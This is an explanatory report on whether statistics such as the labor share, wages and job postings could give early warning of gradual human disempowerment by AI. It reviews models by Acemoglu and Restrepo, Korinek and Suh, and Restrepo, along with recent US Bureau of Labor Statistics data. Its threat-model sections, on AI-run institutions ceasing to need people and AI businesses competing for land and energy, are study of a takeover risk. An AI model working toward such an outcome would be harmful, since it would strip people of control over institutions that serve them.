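# Measuring the erosion of human economic leverage as an early warning of disempowerment

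## What is human economic leverage, and why might AI erode it?

Human economic leverage is the influence people have over an institution because it needs something they can withhold. Employers need work, governments need taxes, and companies need customers who spend. These needs help explain why companies offer good pay, why governments build schools, and why both sometimes give way to demands they would rather refuse. Several researchers argue that AI could gradually remove these needs by offering a cheaper substitute for what people supply. Elections, companies and courts might carry on much as before while people's influence over them declined. If so, economic statistics might show the change early. Candidates include the share of national income that goes to workers, employment in leading companies, and the mix of taxes that governments collect.

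People have economic leverage over an institution when it needs their work and they are able to withhold it. Warehouse staff who cannot afford a week without pay have little leverage, even if the warehouse depends on them completely. A typist who is free to resign also has little if the firm has already bought dictation software. Leverage therefore depends on how much it would cost the institution to replace people or do without them, and on whether those people can withstand the consequences of holding out. AI erodes it mainly by making people cheaper to replace. The threat of withholding work can be effective even if nobody carries it out. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes this point in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, where he says that besides striking, rebelling and voting, people can simply not be around to do the work, and that for now the system has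 to take this into account.

Leverage is different from income, welfare or formal rights. A retired engineer on a generous pension has more money than most people who work, lives well, and has the same vote as anyone else. But she has no leverage in any workplace, because no employer would have to replace her if she stayed at home. Her taxes and spending give her a little leverage of other kinds. If everyone in a country lived as she does, statistics on income or poverty would show no problem, even though the country's companies needed nobody's work.

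*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, uses the term "economic leverage" and says that losing it matters because people who lose it also lose political and social influence. Most of the dispute is about whether the economic loss would lead to the political one.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, published by Jan Kulveit and colleagues in January 2025, gives the fullest statement of the worry. It argues that incremental improvement in AI is enough to disempower people, even if AI systems never seek power. Most stories of AI catastrophe instead involve a sudden loss of control, in which AI systems outmaneuver people or act together against them.

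1. Economies, states and cultures have served people's interests reasonably well because they could not thrive without people taking part in them.
2. AI becomes a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, including paid work, decision making, art and companionship.
3. Managers and officials come under pressure to use the alternative. Those who resist lose ground to those who do not.
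4. Once people's participation is no longer necessary, an institution can grow without people doing well. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has little reason to care whether its citizens have a say.
5. Losses in one area make losses in the others harder to stop. Voters might try to protect human jobs by law, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on shaping law and public opinion, and so become richer still. Meanwhile AI gives states more influence over culture, which makes it harder for citizens to organize.

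The authors use the fifth step to explain why people would not notice what was happening and stop it. This step is also why the authors doubt that a remedy confined to one area would hold.

The first step of this argument is open to question. Kulveit and colleagues hold that institutions have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed human participation. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), who share their worry, make a weaker historical claim in *The Intelligence Curse*. They give three reasons why states came to care more about their people over the past few centuries: the moral and political ideas of the Enlightenment, growing wealth and technology, and the state's own interest in a free, prosperous and educated population. AI threatens the third most directly. If the other two explain much of the change, losing the third would be harmful but might not be decisive.

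The second step depends on a forecast that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume this. If progress stopped before AI could do some essential kinds of work, institutions would still need the people who do them.

Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Disempowerment is relative when people's share of resources and influence shrinks, even if they live better than ever. It is absolute when people become less able to secure what they need, and they may eventually struggle to feed and house themselves. Suppose an economy grows from 100 units to 10,000 while the part that people control grows from 100 to 500. People are then five times as rich but control a twentieth of the economy, down from all of it, which is a relative loss but not an absolute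 one. Kulveit and colleagues fear that relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment, because AI-run businesses would compete for the land, energy and other resources that people need in large amounts to stay alive and well.

Neither kind has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent when people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. The paper adds that handing decisions to automated systems does not necessarily lead to permanent disempowerment. An early warning is useful when people have lost some influence but can still regain it.

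### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion by looking at incentives. They argue that powerful actors (states, corporations and large bureaucracies) care about ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because people affect whether the powerful keep their power, through votes or credible threats. One of their examples is the free meals and laundry service at Silicon Valley companies. Laundry adds nothing to revenue, but companies provide it because it may keep an engineer from leaving for a competitor.

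Drago and Laine define labor as human mental and physical effort that produces something of value. Capital is what people have built and use in production, such as factories, data centers and software, and they also use the word for the money that buys these things. They think AI's main economic effect is to make capital an increasingly general substitute for labor. For most people, the value of their labor is their "main lever of power", so that lever weakens as capital becomes a better substitute for labor.

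Drago and Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for what happens when powerful actors who create and use general AI lose their incentive to invest in people. The name alludes to the resource curse, the tendency of some states that depend on oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. For example, governments fund schools partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax. If graduates will never earn much, that return disappears. A common reply to forecasts of mass automation is that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine accept that this demand may last, but ask who would pay for the teachers.

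People would still have leverage as customers, but Drago and Laine do not expect it to protect them for long. Most people pay for their purchases with wages, so those who stop earning also lose that leverage, and companies can sell to one another and to the owners of AI instead. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a position paper, uses the same reasoning to argue that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

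The two accounts differ over who loses. Drago and Laine mostly describe ordinary people losing out to a small group that controls AI and is probably human, "at least for a while". Kulveit and colleagues think the process could eventually disempower nearly everyone, including that small group. It would be hard to tell the two apart from economic statistics in the early years, because workers' economic position would weaken in both.

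### Do votes, law and ownership make up for lost wages?

The main objection is that wages are only one source of influence. People who no longer earn them could still vote, go to court, and own the companies and machines that do the work.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, considers who would receive the income from AI labor. If AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to the humans who own it. If they do earn wages, competition among copies may push those wages down to the cost of running the computers. If wages stay high, governments can tax them at more than half and give the money to people. Davidson accepts that all this points to a heavy concentration of economic power, since only a small fraction of people own much, but he does not accept that everyone loses. He sees no reason why the few dozen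 people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would let themselves be disempowered, provided their AI systems are aligned, meaning that the systems do what these people want and tell them the truth. He finds it coherent that all humans could lose power despite aligned AI, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

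Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) uses a historical case to dispute the argument that humans can keep power by owning capital. On the eve of the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital in Europe and controlled its politics. Within one or two centuries they had become relatively unimportant. Millidge argues that this happened partly because the new fortunes came from factories and railways, in which owning farmland gave no automatic stake, and because nobody could buy a share of every new venture, which is still true. Millidge also argues that owners have limited control over the managers who run their companies, and would have less over faster, better-informed AI managers.

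Growth could also erode human leverage by diluting the share of wealth that people own. If newcomers capture and keep even 1 percent of the value in each round of growth, the original owners hold 0.99 to the power n of the total after n rounds, which is about half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents capture less than half of new value, and even at one half their share would fall below 1 percent after seven rounds. This calculation applies to humanity as a whole only if the newcomers are AI systems that own wealth themselves. Davidson sees no competitive pressure for AI systems to own capital, because a person can let one invest freely and still own the proceeds. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that modern companies already serve distant and ignorant shareholders fairly well.

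Even if humans as a group keep their capital, most individuals have little of it. Philip Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that under full automation, a global, highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. For most people, then, the ownership argument depends on governments taxing owners on their behalf, which again raises the question of why governments would do so.

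Matthew Barnett offers a legal version of the objection in an exchange about the Kulveit paper. He notes that every individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet lives in reasonable safety because the law protects people and their property. Retired people live comfortably on savings, investments and public benefits without working. The comparison is fair, but it only shows how a minority without workplace leverage fares when the majority has plenty. Today's pensioners live among workers whom companies and governments still need, and most of those workers expect to draw a pension themselves. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, raised the harder case in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025. A small group of humans might nominally own a machine economy hundreds of times the size of today's while producing nothing and deciding nothing, and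 it is unclear whether anyone would keep respecting their property rights. Duvenaud grants that others might still respect those rights, since keeping humans alive would be very cheap.

Reasoning alone can't settle this question, but the two sides agree on more than the heated debate suggests. Davidson accepts that people would lose their wages, and that states would then have less incentive to put citizens' interests first. The two sides disagree about how much protection would remain, and for whom. Davidson also thinks there is less reason to worry because the process will be slow, so people will understand the problem better as it develops and can respond then. But they can do this only if someone can observe the process as it happens.

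### From leverage to statistics

The labor share is the closest official figure to human economic leverage, which no statistical office measures. It is the part of the income from production that goes to people for their work.

Suppose a bakery sells $1,000,000 of bread in a year and spends $400,000 on flour, electricity and other supplies. The remaining $600,000 is the income the bakery has produced. If the staff receive $360,000 of it in wages and benefits, the gross labor share is 60 percent. The other $240,000 goes to the owners of the ovens, the building and the business, but part of it only offsets depreciation, the wearing out of capital such as ovens. If depreciation is $60,000 for the year, $540,000 of income is left, and the net labor share is $360,000 divided by $540,000, or 67 percent. With W for labor income, Y for total income and D for depreciation, the gross share is W/Y and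 the net share is W/(Y − D). An owner who also works behind the counter earns part of her profit through labor, so statisticians add an estimate of self-employed people's labor income to W.

Suppose the bakery now buys machines that do half the work, and its wage bill falls to $180,000 while its gross income stays at $600,000. The gross labor share drops to 30 percent, and the bakers lose leverage because the bakery could manage a strike far more easily. Suppose instead that the only rival in town closes, and the bakery raises its prices until its gross income reaches $720,000. Wages are still $360,000, so the labor share drops to 50 percent, even though the bakery needs its bakers as much as before.

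Kulveit and colleagues would like to see the labor share tracked, along with other measures, and other writers have suggested more. Four tests help judge how well any of these measures would serve as a warning.

1. Does it track leverage and not something else? The bakery with no rival fails this test. So would a measure of household income that rose because of generous benefits, since benefits add to people's income without making anyone need their work.
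2. Does it move early? A leading indicator changes before the event it is meant to signal, here before people lose the means to respond. Leverage can disappear ahead of jobs. An employer who could replace a team next month can refuse it a raise today, and the payroll figures will show no change in headcount.
3. Does it separate AI from other causes? Foreign competition, weaker unions, an aging population and changes in tax law can all move the same figures. A fall from one of these causes may still be a real loss of leverage, but it calls for a different response and says little about what AI will do next.
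4. Do statisticians publish it promptly and reliably? A figure that arrives two years late, or that later revisions can reverse, is a poor basis for action if AI spreads through the economy within a few years. Private data on hiring or AI use often come out faster than official accounts, but they cover fewer people, and the companies that hold them can stop publishing at any time.

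## What do economic models predict for wages as AI takes over work?

In most economic models of advanced automation, people's share of income falls as machines take over their work. The models differ much more about wages, which may keep rising, rise and then collapse, or collapse and later recover. Which path wages take depends mainly on how much work only people can do and how fast businesses build up capital. Wages can therefore rise for years while people's economic leverage shrinks.

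### How automation changes the demand for workers

Most of this research builds on the task model, in which output comes from many tasks, each done by workers or by capital. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses it to explain why automation sometimes raises the demand for workers and sometimes lowers it. One example in the paper is making a shirt, which takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales. Suppose a shirtmaker buys machines that weave. The weavers lose their work, which is the displacement effect. Shirts also become cheaper to make, so the firm sells more of them and needs more people for the tasks that machines can't do, which is the productivity effect. Later the firm may create new tasks, such as computerized design, and hire people to do them, which is the reinstatement effect.

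A firm's wage bill equals the value it adds multiplied by its labor share. Automation lowers the labor share by displacing workers but raises the value added by increasing productivity, so the wage bill can rise or fall. Workers do worst when a machine is barely cheaper than the people it replaces, because it takes over their tasks and adds little to output.

The elasticity of substitution is the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labor used when their relative price changes by one percent. In the simplest case, it equals one and each task takes a fixed share of spending, so labor's share of income equals the fraction of tasks that people do. If people do 60 of 100 equally important tasks, the labor share is 60 percent. If machines take over ten of those tasks, it drops to 50 percent. If ten new tasks for people then replace ten that machines did, it returns to 60 percent.

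Acemoglu and Restrepo think new tasks helped offset automation in the past. About half of US employment growth from 1980 to 2015 came in occupations where job titles or tasks changed. If new tasks kept arriving, AI might leave labor's share of income roughly unchanged. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the share settles at about 60 percent when new tasks fully offset automation and about 40 percent when there are no new tasks.

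In the task model, automating more tasks lowers an industry's labor share whatever the elasticity of substitution, but adding more AI to tasks it already does may not. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI capital lowers the labor share only if the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI is above one, and estimates of such elasticities are disputed.

### Why pay can rise while the labor share falls

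The average wage equals the labor share multiplied by output per worker. Suppose the average worker produces $100,000 a year and the labor share is 0.60, so average pay is $60,000. AI then takes over some tasks, the share falls to 0.50, and output per worker rises 30 percent to $130,000. Average pay is now $65,000, about 8 percent more. With the same fall in the labor share, average pay would stay at $60,000 if output per worker rose 20 percent and fall to $55,000 if it rose only 10 percent.

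Wages and the labor share measure different aspects of leverage. In a competitive market, a worker's wage is roughly what the employer loses if that worker leaves, and in this example the loss has grown. The labor share measures such losses relative to total output. If 1 percent of workers stop working, output falls by about 0.6 percent when the share is 0.60 and by about 0.5 percent when it is 0.50. The loss from a large walkout is greater than this if the remaining tasks depend on the ones no longer being done. Influence over a government or a large company probably depends more on the relative loss, because a richer institution can more easily afford to lose a given sum.

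Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the fall in labor's share of income accounts for about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and that a further fall would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they study. The estimate looks fragile because their formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so counting capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would change the answer. They also assume competitive markets, and they expect a falling share to reduce wages if companies' market power causes it. Even if their estimate is wrong, wages can rise while labor's share falls, as long as output per hour grows fast enough.

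### Korinek and Suh: why wages might collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study what happens as machines approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading a student's expression, and rank them by complexity, which they interpret as the amount of computation a machine needs. In their model, machines can perform more complex tasks every year. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, perhaps because the brain's computing capacity is finite, machines can eventually perform them all, but if complexity has no upper limit, some tasks always remain for people.

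Wages can collapse well before machines can do every task. Output requires all the tasks, and a unit of labor earns more than a unit of capital only while labor is scarcer. Automating another task spreads the existing capital over more tasks and concentrates workers in fewer. Labor stops being scarcer than capital when the automated fraction of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labor. From then on, a unit of labor earns only what a unit of capital earns.

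Korinek and Suh's formulas give the following values when capital and labor are equally plentiful and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Output and wages both start at 1.

| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 20% | 1.47 | 1.38 | 94% |
| 30% | 1.72 | 1.46 | 84% |
| 40% | 1.92 | 1.33 | 69% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

The labor share falls from the start, but wages rise until machines do about 30 percent of tasks. The labor share gives less warning in a second example, with ten times as much capital as labor and an elasticity of 0.2. Wages peak when machines do just over 80 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent. The labor share is still about 84 percent when wages peak, but drops to 9 percent by the time machines do 91 percent of tasks.

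These examples hold the amount of capital fixed. In practice, businesses respond to automation by investing, which makes labor relatively scarce again. Wages therefore depend on how fast investment grows relative to automation. If task complexity has no limit, there are three possible outcomes. With Korinek and Suh's illustrative values, capital can grow by 18 percent a year in the long run, far faster than in any rich country today.

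- If machines take over less than 9 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, wages keep growing and the labor share settles above zero.
- Between 9 and 18 percent, wages grow forever but more slowly than output. At 12 percent, wages grow 12 percent a year while output grows 18 percent, so the labor share halves about every 12 years. The paper's text gives a limit of one for the labor share in this range, but the growth rates it derives imply zero.
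- Above 18 percent, wages collapse and then stagnate, and the labor share tends to zero.

If complexity does have a limit, no amount of saving prevents wages from collapsing. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. When full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. They also simulate a burst of automation that leaves many hard tasks for people. Wages also collapse in that case, but start to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up.

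Some extensions of the model change its predictions. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall even when human tasks have no maximum complexity. If AI automates research as well, faster technical progress can raise wages again after a collapse. When workers differ in skill, average wages can hide growing inequality, because a shrinking group of highly skilled people may earn more and more while most workers' pay collapses.

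It is unclear whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. People have kept inventing new jobs, which might suggest there is no maximum. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Prompt engineering, for example, involves defining a goal, writing, reading and judging, which people did long before AI. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, points out that the only chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* is inspired by the 20-year scenario, which assumes a maximum complexity. Nottingham also passes on an argument from Philip Trammell, who studies the economics of advanced AI, that high wages are themselves a reason to automate. This weakens the optimistic case, because Korinek and Suh treat the pace of automation as given, when it would probably speed up wherever wages stayed high.

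The race also depends on who finances the investment. Part of the money comes from workers' savings, so workers can withhold savings as well as labor. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) uses "breakaway" to mean the point at which savings from capital and AI income can finance further automation without any contribution from workers. In its model, investors who expect labor income to shrink may begin to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful. Statistics on who finances investment might therefore show a loss of leverage that wages do not.

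### Restrepo: what people earn once AI can do everything

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AGI will exist and that compute, the economy's stock of computing resources, will grow without limit. It divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing food and energy, advancing science, and national security. Supplementary work can stay fixed without holding back growth, and probably includes the arts, hospitality and customer support.

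AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it. Suppose only people maintained power stations. As the rest of the economy grew, maintenance would become more and more valuable, until using compute to do it became profitable. After that, a maintenance worker's wage equals the value of the compute she saves. If replacing an hour of her work takes 50 units of compute, and each unit can produce $2 of output elsewhere, she earns $100 an hour. The value of the compute needed to replace people also caps wages in supplementary work, because if workers there earned more, automating their work would be profitable.

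The ceiling on wages does not rise as the economy acquires more compute, so labor's maximum share of income falls. Suppose replacing everyone's work would take 1,000 units of compute. Labor receives at most half of all income if the economy has another 1,000 units in its machines, and at most 1 percent if it has 99,000. In general, if H is the compute needed to replace all human work and Q is the compute in machines, the labor share cannot exceed H/(Q + H), which tends to zero as Q grows.

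By the estimates Restrepo cites, the world is still far from this limit. They put all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and a single brain at 10¹⁵ or more, so computing capacity would have to grow several thousandfold to match eight billion brains. These figures are rough, though, and doing a person's job may take much less compute than a brain has.

Restrepo also shows that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. People could in principle set up a zone without AI and produce what they produce today, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least that much outside it. The argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI companies for land or energy. Even if it holds, some people's wages could fall, since some skills can lose most of their value. People would also lose more leverage than pay. Restrepo writes that "we would not be missed" in the AGI world,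 whereas the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today.

How much warning people would get depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, employers automate each kind of work gradually, as it becomes affordable, and wages change without sudden jumps. If compute is plentiful but developers have not yet worked out how to automate a task, a breakthrough can cause an immediate fall in pay. Until then, workers with the last skill AI lacks may earn a large premium. High pay in an occupation could therefore reflect how hard its workers are to replace now, without indicating whether they will still be hard to replace next year.

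### Would people keep paying for human work?

Several replies to Restrepo argue that some essential work will stay human. Machines struggle with physical skills that people find easy, and *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers what happens if machines can never do one essential physical task. If physical work always accounts for 20 percent of spending, the labor share settles at 20 percent instead of zero. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument about the work of checking AI's output. Both replies reject Restrepo's assumption that AI can eventually do everything, so their disagreement with him is mainly about technology. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, focuses more on timing. He compares production to a chain with weak links and argues that growth will not accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of them.

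People may also want some services because a human provides them, a possibility Trammell examines in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Once machines make cars, clothes and food in enormous quantities, even someone who mildly likes live music would rather have a concert ticket than twice as much of everything else. If machine-made goods lose value quickly enough as they become more abundant, the share of spending that goes to human performers rises, and in theory the labor share could approach 100 percent.

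Trammell nevertheless expects human services to slow the fall in the labor share without reversing it. Other things will stay scarce too, including land and natural resources. Human services take up time that people could spend on better machine-made entertainment. And inventors will keep finding new things for capital to make. Coca-Cola's original drink, for example, fell from over half of US soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today, largely because other companies developed alternatives. Performers face the same kind of competition, and US wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6 percent of GDP.

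The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), is more optimistic. He expects spending to move toward a "relational sector", including teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality, in which the human is part of what customers pay for. Rich households already spend proportionally more on labor-intensive goods and services. In an experiment with art prints, people valued human-made work 44 percent more when it was the only copy, but AI-generated work only 21 percent more. Imas accepts that the labor share may fall and claims only that it will remain substantial.

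Trammell replied in the comments that today's rich and poor choose from the same range of goods, so comparing them cannot show what people will buy once AI has invented new ones. This seems right for the distant future, but over the next decade or two, growth in care, teaching and hospitality could still keep many people employed.

Even then, a high labor share would be a poor guide to leverage over the state. Musicians and waiters could strike without interrupting electricity, food supplies or the army. The labor share counts a dollar paid to a musician the same as a dollar paid to a power station worker, although a government has much more to fear from losing the power station's staff.

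### Which statistics would move first?

The amount of human work can change before its share of income does. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models AI carrying out tasks while people partly evaluate the results. In this model, better AI always reduces the human work needed to carry out a given amount of output, but it reduces labor's share of the cost of carrying it out only if the elasticity of substitution is above one. Hours per unit of output could therefore provide a warning even if the labor share never falls. Total hours may not provide one, because cheaper output can lead customers to buy more.

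Hiring is likely to change earlier still. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, expects hiring freezes to come before layoffs or lower wages because firms can just stop creating new positions. Nobody loses a job in a freeze, so unemployment claims don't rise. Chen warns of an "observation gap" in which displacement is well under way before it appears in the usual statistics. A freeze would show up in job postings, but with a lag, and postings also fall in ordinary recessions.

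Average pay is among the least reliable signals of declining economic leverage. Edhan and Hellman show that near full automation, total labor income can shrink because people hold fewer jobs, while pay in the remaining jobs stays the same or rises. Dividing total labor income by the working-age population, including people without jobs, would avoid this particular error.

| Model | Early signal | Late or misleading signal |
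|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | Fraction of tasks people do; labor share | Average wage, if productivity grows fast |
| Korinek and Suh | Labor share, though sometimes only slightly | Wages, which can rise until shortly before a collapse |
| Restrepo, compute scarce | Compute's share of income | Total wages, which rise throughout |
| Restrepo, breakthroughs scarce | Tests of what AI can do | Pay for skills AI still lacks |
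| *Execution and Evaluation* | Human hours per unit of output | Labor's share of costs, if the elasticity is one or less |
| Chen | Job postings | Layoffs and unemployment claims |
| Edhan and Hellman | Number of jobs people hold; total labor income | Average pay in surviving jobs |

The labor share is more informative than wages in most of these models, but it can't start to fall until firms use the technology. Because the models assume competitive markets in which nobody bargains, they also largely leave out the leverage workers lose before then, when replacing them becomes a credible threat.

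## What does the labor share measure, and where does it stand?

News reports on the US labor share usually cite the Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly series for nonfarm businesses. The latest figure, for the third quarter of 2026, is 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This means that about $53 of every $100 of income these businesses produced paid for work, and the rest covered profits, interest, rent, depreciation and some taxes. Other series give quite different levels for the same economy, and the bureau often revises recent quarters by about half a percentage point.

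### How the official series works

The labor share is pay divided by output, both in current dollars. The technical notes to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) explain what each includes.

Pay includes wages, salaries, employers' contributions to benefit plans and employers' payroll taxes. The bureau takes total employee compensation from the national accounts, the official record of the country's income and output, and subtracts what government, nonprofits and households pay their employees. It then adds an estimate for the self-employed by assuming they earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector. Suppose a self-employed plumber works 2,000 hours a year in a sector where employees average $45 an hour. The bureau credits her with $90,000 of labor income, whatever her business earned. If it earned $200,000, the other $110,000 counts as capital income.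 If it earned $60,000, her capital income is minus $30,000.

Output is gross domestic product (GDP) without farms, general government, nonprofits and households. The household part includes the rent that homeowners are assumed to pay themselves. In 2025, output by this definition was about 76 percent of GDP. The bureau does not subtract depreciation, so its labor share is a gross share.

These choices limit how well the series measures leverage. It excludes government workers such as soldiers, police officers and public school teachers, so the share would not change if the state no longer needed them. A chief executive's salary counts as pay for work just as a cleaner's does, so the share can hold steady while most workers' pay falls behind.

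The bureau publishes a first estimate about five weeks after a quarter ends and a second about four weeks later. For the second quarter of 2026, the dates were August 6 and September 3. This is fast for official statistics, but a 43-day government shutdown delayed the release for the third quarter of 2025 by two months, to January 8, 2026, as The Productivity Institute noted.

### Pay, prices and productivity

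The labor share is tied by arithmetic to three better-known figures. Let w be hourly pay, H the hours worked, p the price of output and q its quantity. The labor share is then wH/(pq). Productivity is output per hour, or q/H, so the share also equals hourly pay divided by price times productivity. For small changes, this gives a simple rule:

change in labor share ≈ growth in hourly pay − growth in prices − growth in productivity

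All three terms are percentages. The share falls whenever hourly pay grows more slowly than prices and productivity combined. The formula uses the prices of what businesses produce, which can rise faster or slower than consumer prices.

Suppose a worker earns $30 and produces $55 of output an hour, which makes the labor share 54.5 percent. Over the next year her pay rises 3 percent, the price of what she makes 3 percent and her productivity 2 percent. She now earns $30.90 an hour and produces $57.78, so the share is 53.5 percent. The rule gives the same result, because 3 − 3 − 2 is −2, and 2 percent of 54.5 is about one percentage point.

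In the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay grew at an annual rate of 2.6 percent, productivity at 1.4 percent and business prices at 7.4 percent, according to the bureau's September release. At those rates, the labor share would fall at an annual rate of 5.8 percent, or about 1.5 percent in the quarter, from 53.7 percent to 52.9 percent. The bureau published 52.8 percent, and rounding can account for the difference.

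Most of that drop came from prices. Productivity grew more slowly than its long-run average of 2.1 percent a year, and hours worked rose slightly. If prices had grown at 2 percent, with the same pay and productivity, the share would have fallen at an annual rate of only 0.8 percent. Profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations grew at an annual rate of 43 percent, the fastest in five years. On these figures, American business looked more like the bakery that raised its prices after its rival closed than the one that bought machines, so the fall is weak evidence that employers needed people less.

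The third quarter looks a little more like automation. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), citing the bureau's November 5 release, reports that output grew at an annual rate of 3.7 percent while hours grew 0.1 percent. Productivity rose 3.6 percent and hourly pay 2.9 percent. But single quarters of fast productivity growth are common, and since the end of 2019 productivity has grown 2.2 percent a year, almost exactly its average since 1947.

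### The record since 1947

The labor share was 66.2 percent at the end of 1960, the highest point charted in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). It was 63.9 percent at the start of 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. It fell about two points in those four decades, then about eleven in the next 26 years.

The decline since 2000 has been uneven. In Phillips's chart, the share has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. More than half of the fall since 2000 had therefore happened by 2010, long before companies began using generative AI. The latest readings are about a percentage point below that range. That drop is small compared with the one in the 2000s, so we can't infer from the current level alone that something new has started.

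### Why other series give other levels

A different official figure, employee compensation as a share of gross domestic income, made headlines in December 2026. It was 49.6 percent in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is everything that people and companies earn from production, and in theory it equals GDP. On current course, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of gross domestic income.

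This figure is more than three points below the bureau's 53.0 percent for the same quarter, mainly because it covers the whole economy and counts only employees. Imagine an economy that produces $100 of income:

| Part of the economy | Income produced | Employee pay | Estimate for the self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | $77 | $37 | $4 |
| Government and nonprofits | $14 | $12 | $0 |
| Housing | $9 | $0 | $0 |
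| Total | $100 | $49 | $4 |

The bureau's method gives $41 divided by $77, or 53 percent. Dividing employee pay by all income gives 49 percent. The choice of method makes nobody better or worse off, and the 50 percent line has no special economic meaning. A country could cross it because rents rose or because more people became self-employed.

Both measures were falling in the first quarter of 2026. The Wall Street Journal's Greg Ip calculated a labor share of 51 percent of gross domestic income, while the bureau's figure was 54.1 percent, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2026).

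A third series, also from the bureau, covers nonfinancial corporations, which produce about 51 percent of GDP. Their workers are all employees, so the series needs no estimate for the self-employed. In the September data, the labor share of these corporations was 6.7 percent lower than in 2017, while the share for all nonfarm businesses was 6.6 percent lower. The estimate for the self-employed therefore explains almost none of the decline since 2017, though it may matter more over longer periods.

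Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, describe labor's share as stable at about 60 percent. They rely on the Penn World Table, a database that economists built to compare output and incomes across countries. It covers the whole economy and adds an estimate for the self-employed to employees' pay, which is one reason its level is higher than 49.6 percent. For an early warning, each series is best compared with its own past. Someone who took a stable 60 percent as normal might see 53 percent in the bureau's series and conclude that a collapse had begun, when much of the gap came from switching series. The share in the bureau's series has not been stable, having fallen by about a sixth since 2000.

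Comparisons between countries need even more care. Suppose that work earns 60 percent of income in two countries, but everyone in the first is an employee, while a third of the income from work in the second goes to self-employed farmers and shopkeepers. Employee compensation is then 60 percent of income in the first country and 40 percent in the second. If the farmers take factory jobs, the second country's figure rises toward 60 percent even if work as a whole earns no more than before. This problem is larger in countries such as China and India, where many people work for themselves, than in the United States. Without an adjustment for self-employment, the share in such a country could rise even as workers in its factories and offices lose leverage.

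### How far the early figures move

In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the labor share had fallen to a record low of 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025. In May, the bureau first reported the share for the first quarter of 2026 as 54.1 percent, which was also a record low because the bureau had since revised the earlier figure to above 54.1 percent. The same thing happened in the autumn. The bureau reported 52.8 percent for the second quarter in September, then 53.0 percent for the third quarter in November, and the higher figure was again the lowest in the series.

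The table follows four quarters through these revisions. The last column is estimated by working backward from the 53.0 percent published in November, using the growth rates the bureau released that day. The rate for the third quarter of 2025 comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* series, and the rates for the first half of 2026 come from its *Business Sector* series, which covers the same businesses plus farms.

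| Quarter | First figure | Later figure | Implied by the November data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 53.8% | about 54.2% (September 2026) | about 53.9% |
| Q1 2026 | 54.1% | 53.7% (August 2026) | about 54.1% |
| Q2 2026 | 52.9% | 52.8% (September 2026) | about 53.4% |
| Q3 2026 | 53.0% | | |

The labor share for the first quarter of 2026 was first estimated at 54.1 percent, then revised to 53.7 percent. Both figures circulated for months, and Scheid (2026) was still using 54.1 percent on June 30. The November data suggest that the first estimate may have been more accurate.

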